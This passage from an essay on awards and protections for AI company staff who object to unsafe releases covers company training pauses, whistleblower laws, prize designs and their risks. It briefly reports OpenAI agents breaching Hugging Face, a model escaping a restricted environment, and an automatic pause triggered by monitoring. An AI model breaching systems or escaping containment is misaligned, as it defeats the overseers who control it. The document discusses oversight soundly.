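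### Pauses without a named objector

Companies have sometimes slowed down voluntarily, and objections that worked are most likely to be found behind these decisions. The clearest example is OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which the company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on its results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after that.

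OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra's cyber capability. Staff must have produced that evidence and recommended a response, but the statement describes every decision as the company's and names no employee. It does not show whether anyone had to argue for the pause.

The pause also affected training, not a finished product. Liu (2026) reports in Yicai's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the delay would affect later ones. Liu also reports that some people online doubted the explanation, because outsiders could not inspect the safeguards and a company might cite safety to hide a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI published detailed changes to its security, which makes their doubts less convincing, but it controlled all the evidence.

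TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September after another model escaped from a restricted environment. Both pauses followed a visible failure.

One of the changes OpenAI made in August could do more for cautious staff than an award. When its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An employee who wants to continue has to justify it, so stopping takes little courage and a false alarm is no embarrassment. OpenAI applies this rule to training and internal use, but a company could treat releases the same way. The engineer's launch would then stop automatically unless someone could show that the test covered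 the final version.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to get better security for the model and stronger evidence that it would behave as intended (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes laws that would require risk assessments and audits and limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that it does not go far enough.

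Amodei writes that "we" decided on the delay and credits no employee with proposing it. There may have been no single person to credit, but a company also has reasons not to name one. Thanking an engineer who had demanded a delay would reveal that others had wanted to go ahead, and could make the decision look like a concession. Meanwhile, the chief executive who announces the delay receives much of the public praise.

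Amodei describes a quieter way for staff to influence safety. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He offers no data, and he has a motive to present his company as a good example. But if he is right, talented people can put pressure on a company before they have any stock there to lose.

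None of this shows whether an ordinary engineer's objection has ever stopped a dangerous release. In most published cases the internal process failed, because employees who are satisfied with how their objection was handled have no reason to contact a journalist. The cases are good evidence that some objectors suffer serious consequences, but poor evidence of how many do. There is no figure for AI staff comparable to the retaliation rate in the American fraud lawsuits described earlier.

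A company could easily produce better evidence by publishing how many safety objections staff made each year, how many led to further tests or a delay, and how many of the people who objected were still there a year later. This would not reveal technical secrets, and an engineer deciding whether to object could judge her prospects better from these figures than from famous cases. The figures might also show that quiet objections usually succeed, which would give staff a strong reason to speak up.

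### What companies promise

Formal channels have improved since 2024. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024, published its policy on raising concerns that October, and expanded the policy in January 2026. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI's case study of Kokotajlo cautions that the ban may be a voluntary promise that employees cannot enforce in court, and that it is unclear how separate investigators are from the company's lawyers and executives.

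The Future of Life Institute has scored companies on whether they state clearly that their secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety concerns. In the January 2026 results that AIWI cites, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. A zero means the company had disclosed no such protection, so some of these companies may treat objectors better than their scores indicate. The scores predate Google's promise to its British staff.

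AIWI's accounts of the policies describe protection from punishment but no reward for raising a concern. Employees can't easily rely on that protection when the reason for a dismissal is disputed. OpenAI banned retaliation before it dismissed the three researchers, and says it complied with the ban because it dismissed them for another reason. The ban would protect employees better if someone independent could examine the evidence before a dismissal took effect.

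Outside evaluators could also give staff someone neutral to talk to. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, which Altman has called "a great idea". An evaluator who can open the test logs might notice the missing test without anyone having to report it. But Korbak's account suggests that an employee who answers an evaluator's questions could be at risk, so companies would need to state in advance what that employee may share.

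### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires the largest developers to let those employees report anonymously inside the company. An engineer who runs safety tests would probably qualify, but a programmer on another team who came across the test logs might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could use the law and weakened some of its safeguards.

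The law protects disclosures, but a refusal is not always a disclosure. California's Labor Code separately protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. This would help the engineer if approving the release meant signing a statement that the law forbids, but not if she refused to approve a lawful release because she considered it dangerous. Sayidali and colleagues note that most other American states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York an exception.

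A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, along with contractors and colleagues who help them. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an engineer in Europe could argue that skipping a test was a breach. Her case would be weaker if the team had run the test and she only thought it was too easy.

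The most ambitious American proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them that August. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the original bill would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and protect reports to a supervisor. A person who suffered retaliation could get their job back, twice their lost wages and compensation for other damage, and an employment contract could not take these rights away.

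The bill would still not clearly cover the engineer's case. It covers breaches of federal law and inadequate responses to a specific danger, but Luskin notes that it does not expressly cover a company's failure to follow its own safety rules. Skipping the test is that kind of failure, so the engineer would have to argue that releasing a model without it was an inadequate response to the danger of biological weapons. That argument seems reasonable, but it is less certain than pointing to the broken rule.

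AI staff also face pressures that older whistleblower laws were not written to address. In a July 2026 guide, AIWI recommends specific protection for people paid largely in stock and for foreign employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job. It also recommends covering reports that people make as part of their normal duties. Otherwise, a company could argue that a safety tester who reported a missing test was only doing her job and so did not count as a whistleblower.

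The bill also would not pay anyone for coming forward. According to Luskin, Congress usually offers such payments only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. Some AI employees could already claim a bounty from the SEC if their company broke securities law, for example by misleading investors about its technology.

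## Designs for an award to AI staff, and the objections to them

None of these laws would pay an engineer for holding up a lawful release that she believes is dangerous, but a proposed AI integrity prize might. The idea followed Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The prize would give about $100,000 a year to someone who has borne a personal cost to keep their integrity while working in AI. Investigators would look into the candidates, and judges with a record of integrity would vote on the winner. The judges would aim to be at least 90% confident of still endorsing their choice ten years later. Judges who only just met this high standard every year for a decade would still have about a 65% chance of coming to regret at least one choice.

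The same proposal would have donors replace half of what whistleblowers lose. People who might otherwise stay silent to protect their retirement savings or their children's school fees could then bear the loss, and giving up the other half would still show that they were sincere. For an employee with $2 million at stake, donors would pay $1 million, as much as ten years of the prize. To justify the expense, the proposer guesses that some foundations would pay $1 million to $10 million to place a person of integrity inside OpenAI.

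Another suggestion is for donors to cover the legal fees and penalties of insiders who break confidentiality agreements. A donor cannot tell whether information is worth the money before hearing it, so trusted experts would hear a broad outline and advise the donor. Insiders might hold back a warning until someone had paid, however, and the donors and experts might also face lawsuits.

Beri and Baker would prefer a government office that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any penalty and advises people who are unsure whether they have enough evidence. The advice might help an engineer who has only an incomplete log, but the money probably would not, because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues point out.

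### Prizes that technology staff have already won

Timnit Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award in September 2026, nearly six years after she lost her job at Google. The award is worth one million Swedish kronor, or about €88,000, according to Demokraatti's *Postimerkkikeräilijän säätiö palkitsi tekoälytutkijan* (2026), a Finnish news report. The foundation honoured her work for digital technology based on justice. The Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reports that the foundation chose four winners from 200 nominations.

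Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won a Whistleblowing Prize from the charity Blueprint for Free Speech in 2023. He and ten other winners shared £25,000 (Schweller, 2023, *2023 Blueprint Whistleblowing Prizes Honor Bravery and Integrity of 11 Whistleblowers*). An equal split would have given him about £2,300, and he was still unemployed when AIWI described his case. Kokotajlo has not had a prize, but he spoke in a US Senate building in 2025 at the National Whistleblower Center's celebration of National Whistleblower Day.

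General whistleblower prizes mostly reward disclosure. The $10,000 Ridenhour Prize for Truth-Telling goes to people or organisations that bring an issue to the public's attention, according to The Ridenhour Prizes' *The Prizes*. In *About the Prizes*, Blueprint for Free Speech defines whistleblowing as disclosing serious wrongdoing, and regrets that thousands of smaller cases go unnoticed and unrewarded. Those cases would probably include an engineer quietly persuading her company to run a missing test.

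### Four designs compared

An award for AI staff could come from an independent foundation, a professional society or the employer. A fund could instead replace lost income. The table shows a reasonable version of each.

| | Outside annual prize | Honour from a professional society | Recognition by the employer | Income replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Current and former staff of any AI company | Anyone working in the society's field | The company's own staff | Anyone who loses pay or stock by objecting |
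| What they must prove | A well-founded objection and a personal cost | That they protected the public despite a risk to their career | A reasonable concern, raised in time | Good faith and the size of the loss |
| Who checks confidential evidence | Investigators, if the company cooperates | Expert members, if the company cooperates | A committee that can open the logs | Lawyers bound to secrecy |
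| When it comes | A year or more later | Often several years later | Within days or weeks | Soon after the loss, or as a promise beforehand |
| What it mainly encourages | Resignation and disclosure | Refusal and disclosure | Escalation | Refusal and resignation |

The rules of an outside prize could cover escalation too, but its jury would most easily learn about people who had left or gone public. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. His announcement drew more than 115 million views. He gave up stock and spoke frankly, so he could win an integrity prize. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so. A jury looking for a well-founded refusal would therefore have no release to examine. The founders of a prize would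 need to decide beforehand whether they want to honour integrity or well-founded refusals.

The Barus award, which engineers first gave to the three men from BART, shows how a professional society might check a case. Carl Barus, who chaired its committee from about 1985 to 1990, gathered internal reports, memos and letters, and interviewed people who knew the facts, so that nothing damaging about a winner would surface later. IEEE SSIT's *Barus Award & Recipients* lists only 12 awards between 1978 and 2018, and none since. An engineer deciding whether to refuse is unlikely to think of an honour this rare. A society could influence her more by publishing examples of what its members consider a reasonable refusal.

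An employer can act fastest and knows most, but it has the most to hide. AIWI warns that people who handle concerns inside a company are obliged to serve the company's interests. A recognition committee would be more trustworthy if it included testers from other teams and an outside evaluator, and excluded anyone responsible for the launch.

Some income replacement already exists. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* compares three funds for AI insiders and puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. Two of the funds, Psst.org and The Signals Network, can pay living expenses during a case as well as legal costs. The third, LASST, specialises in AI safety and pays only legal costs, but does not require proof of financial need. None of the three lists lost stock among the expenses it covers.

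Stock is hard to insure. If a donor had paid Kokotajlo half of his loss on the day he left, he would have received about $1 million for stock that he seems to have kept. A fund could avoid this by lending the money and asking for it back if the company let the employee keep the stock. Unvested stock is even harder to insure, because someone must decide how long the employee would otherwise have stayed. AIWI notes that courts have not settled how to treat it in retaliation cases. For a highly paid researcher, covering half of four years' stock rather than half of one year's could raise the payment by more than $1 million.

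### A three-week delay that nobody hears about

Suppose the engineer objects to the missing test, and the company holds the model back for three weeks. The test exposes a fault in a filter that should block questions about dangerous viruses. The team repairs the filter and launches the model. She keeps her job and her stock, but her manager stops inviting her to planning meetings, and nobody outside the company hears what happened.

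An outside jury would almost certainly overlook her. She has promised to keep the logs secret, and so has every colleague who could nominate her. The company could nominate her itself, but it would have to admit that it had nearly released a faulty model. Even then, a jury looking for personal sacrifice would probably prefer someone who had resigned, because she has lost only her place in some meetings.

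She would have a better chance with a professional society, since the Barus criteria require a risk to the person's career rather than an actual loss. The company would have to let a few of the society's members read the logs under a confidentiality agreement. The society could then publish a citation that left out the company, the model and the fault. Other engineers would learn that someone had rightly stopped a release over a missing test, but they wouldn't learn enough to check their own filters for the same fault.

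Her employer could thank her by the end of the month. Her colleagues already know about the delay, so a public thank-you would reveal little to them. If the chief executive added that he would have thanked her even if the model had passed, other testers would learn that they can safely call for a delay even if they turn out to be wrong. Her manager might also start inviting her to meetings again. But if the executives found the episode embarrassing, she would get nothing and have nobody to appeal to.

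A fund would pay her nothing, because she lost no income. It might still have helped her on the Thursday, when she did not know how the company would react. If the company had dismissed her in the second week, the fund would have been the only one of the four likely to help with her rent.

### Refusers who are wrong, or have something to gain

A prize could encourage people to hold up safe releases, since most objections may be false alarms even when staff judge well. It could also attract people who object for reasons other than safety. An engineer who has already accepted another job will lose her unvested stock anyway, so she could refuse to approve a release in her last week without losing any more money, and leave with a reputation for courage and a chance at $100,000.

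A jury can guard against this by asking for evidence that is hard to invent afterwards, such as a dated message setting out the concern, a record of what the nominee checked, and a test or repair that would have changed her mind. A nominee who cannot name one probably objected to releasing anything at all. The jury should also ask about financial interests. Coxon, for instance, still owns stock in OpenAI, where he worked before joining Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this influenced him, but a jury would look careless if the press reported such a stake before the jury knew about it.

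These checks would catch bad faith more reliably than honest mistakes. Anyone who sets up such an award has to accept that some winners will have delayed a harmless product, and has to say so when announcing the award.

### Going public when an internal fix would do

If prizes go to people whose names are in the news, an engineer might call a journalist about a fault that her own company would have fixed in a day. The evidence from bounties is fairly reassuring. The SEC pays for reports to the government, yet three-quarters of the people who received its awards had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a plea for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In the cases Beri and Baker collected, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% of the last ones went outside, probably because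 internal reports had often failed.

The diplomats' dissent awards avoid the problem by excluding public dissent. That would be too strict for AI companies, some of which disclose no protections for staff who speak up. A better rule might be to give no extra credit for publicity and to ask anyone who skipped the internal channel to explain why. Fear of a particular executive, or a danger only hours away, would be a good explanation.

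### Capture by a company or a political side

An employer that runs its own award could honour someone who corrected a form and ignore someone who questioned a launch. It could also nominate only cases that flatter it for an outside prize. Koch argues that companies under voluntary rules share only what they want to, and notes that OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach of Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it. Staff should therefore be able to nominate a colleague without the company's permission. The employer could also publish the number of objections it received alongside the names of those it honoured, which would make it harder to present one celebrated case as normal practice.

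Outside juries have loyalties too. All four national politicians who had won the Ridenhour Courage Prize by 2024 were Democrats. A recent Truth-Telling Prize went to Erez Reuveni, whom the US Department of Justice fired for telling a court that the government had deported a man in error. The Government Accountability Project sponsors the prize, and its lawyers also spoke for Reuveni, as Americans Who Tell the Truth's *Portrait of Whistleblower Erez Reuveni Unveiled* (2026) recounts. He may well have deserved the prize, but his critics could easily dismiss an award from his own side.

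An AI award would become part of a dispute that is already political. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company. People who favour faster AI development could see an award as a political tool for those who want to slow it down.

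A jury could reduce this suspicion by including people who disagree about how fast AI should advance, publishing its donors' names, and barring organisations from voting if they have represented a candidate. It could also honour an employee who stopped a company from exaggerating a danger, which takes much the same honesty. These steps would not satisfy everyone, but it would help if the jury sometimes made decisions its donors disliked.

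### Exposing the winner, and the company's secrets

Fame can harm whistleblowers as well as protect them. Blueprint gave a 2025 prize to Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive who wrote a critical memoir. Her publisher says in Pan Macmillan's *Sarah Wynn-Williams wins whistleblowing prize* (2025) that Meta claims she may never criticise the company or promote her book. Even an acceptance speech could be a legal risk for someone in her position. Four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases received death threats.

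A jury should announce a winner only after that person has agreed to it and spoken to an independent lawyer. It could also offer to delay the announcement, or to keep the winner anonymous and pay them through a lawyer. An anonymous winner gains less esteem, and a small team may guess who it was. But other engineers would still read what the person did and why the jury approved, and most of the award's influence on them would come from that.

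Companies will also worry that nominations will reveal their secrets. The worry is reasonable, since a file about biological weapons tests could help a competitor or a terrorist. A jury that is careless with confidential information could also get its nominees fired. OpenAI gave mishandling sensitive information as its reason for firing three safety researchers.

The safest approach is for the jury never to hold the secrets. AIWI's *LASST* tells people seeking help to leave out of their first message anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality. AIWI's "Third Opinion" process puts insiders in touch with independent experts before they disclose anything, and does not require them to take the matter further. LawAI has suggested a government office that could receive sensitive reports securely.

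An award jury could put three yes-or-no questions to such an office, or to an evaluator that the company already trusts: whether the engineer objected before the release, whether the records supported her concern, and whether the company changed anything as a result. The jury would not receive the logs. The answers would be enough to judge most cases about a missing test. They would work less well in disputes over whether a test was hard enough, because the jury would need to know what was in the test.

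Transformer describes strong internal channels as a pressure valve that makes staff less likely to take their fears, and their documents, elsewhere. An award for using those channels might have a similar effect and help keep some information confidential, provided that the channels work.

### Luck, heroes and the power to stop a release

Beatrice Fihn made the most basic objection at an award ceremony. "We cannot continue relying on luck and heroes to safeguard humanity," she said, in the Future of Life Institute's *$50,000 award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII* (2018). She thought no single person should ever face Petrov's choice and was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and made a similar argument about AI in *The Atlantic*, writing that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin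 (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

They are right that a company should not need a brave engineer to notice that a test is missing. But the nuclear industry has inspectors and procedures, and it has still needed brave people. Three of the 12 Barus awards went to people who challenged safety in the industry or its regulation. Fihn praised Petrov in the same speech, so she evidently saw no conflict between honouring a hero and trying to make heroes unnecessary.

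How much an award adds to a good system depends on what the system already does. In an invented example, five people could each notice a missing test, and each independently has a 20% chance of objecting. An award raises each person's chance to 25%. The table shows the chance that the launch stops.

| | Without the award | With the award |
|---|---|---|
| Managers heed one objection in five | 13% | 15% |
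| Any objection stops the launch | 67% | 76% |
| Any objection stops the launch, and an independent reviewer catches 90% of missing tests | 97% | 98% |

The award is more useful when staff have the authority to stop a launch. It adds nine percentage points where any tester can do so, compared with two where managers overrule most objections. The award is less necessary where there is independent review, because the reviewer catches nearly everything staff would have reported. It would still matter for problems a reviewer is likely to miss, such as a test that everyone ran correctly but that was too easy.

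In this example, authority and review also raise the chance of stopping the launch far more than the award does. Letting any objection stop the launch raises that chance from 13% to 67% with no award. The numbers are made up, but an award would have to change people's behaviour a great deal to match that.

Legal protection works more like authority. If staff were protected from dismissal, more of them would be close enough to refusing that a modest prize could persuade them. However, the law may not restore the stock they lose, so income replacement may still be needed to cover that loss.

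A few people already have much of this power without a law or a prize. Top researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi quotes an OpenAI investor who thinks chief executives must prioritise safety to keep these researchers. An award would be more useful to a tester the company could replace within a month.

The main danger is that executives might use an award as a substitute for reform, since applauding one objector a year is much easier than letting every tester delay a launch. An employer could make this harder by attaching authority to the award, such as a vote on every release for the following year.
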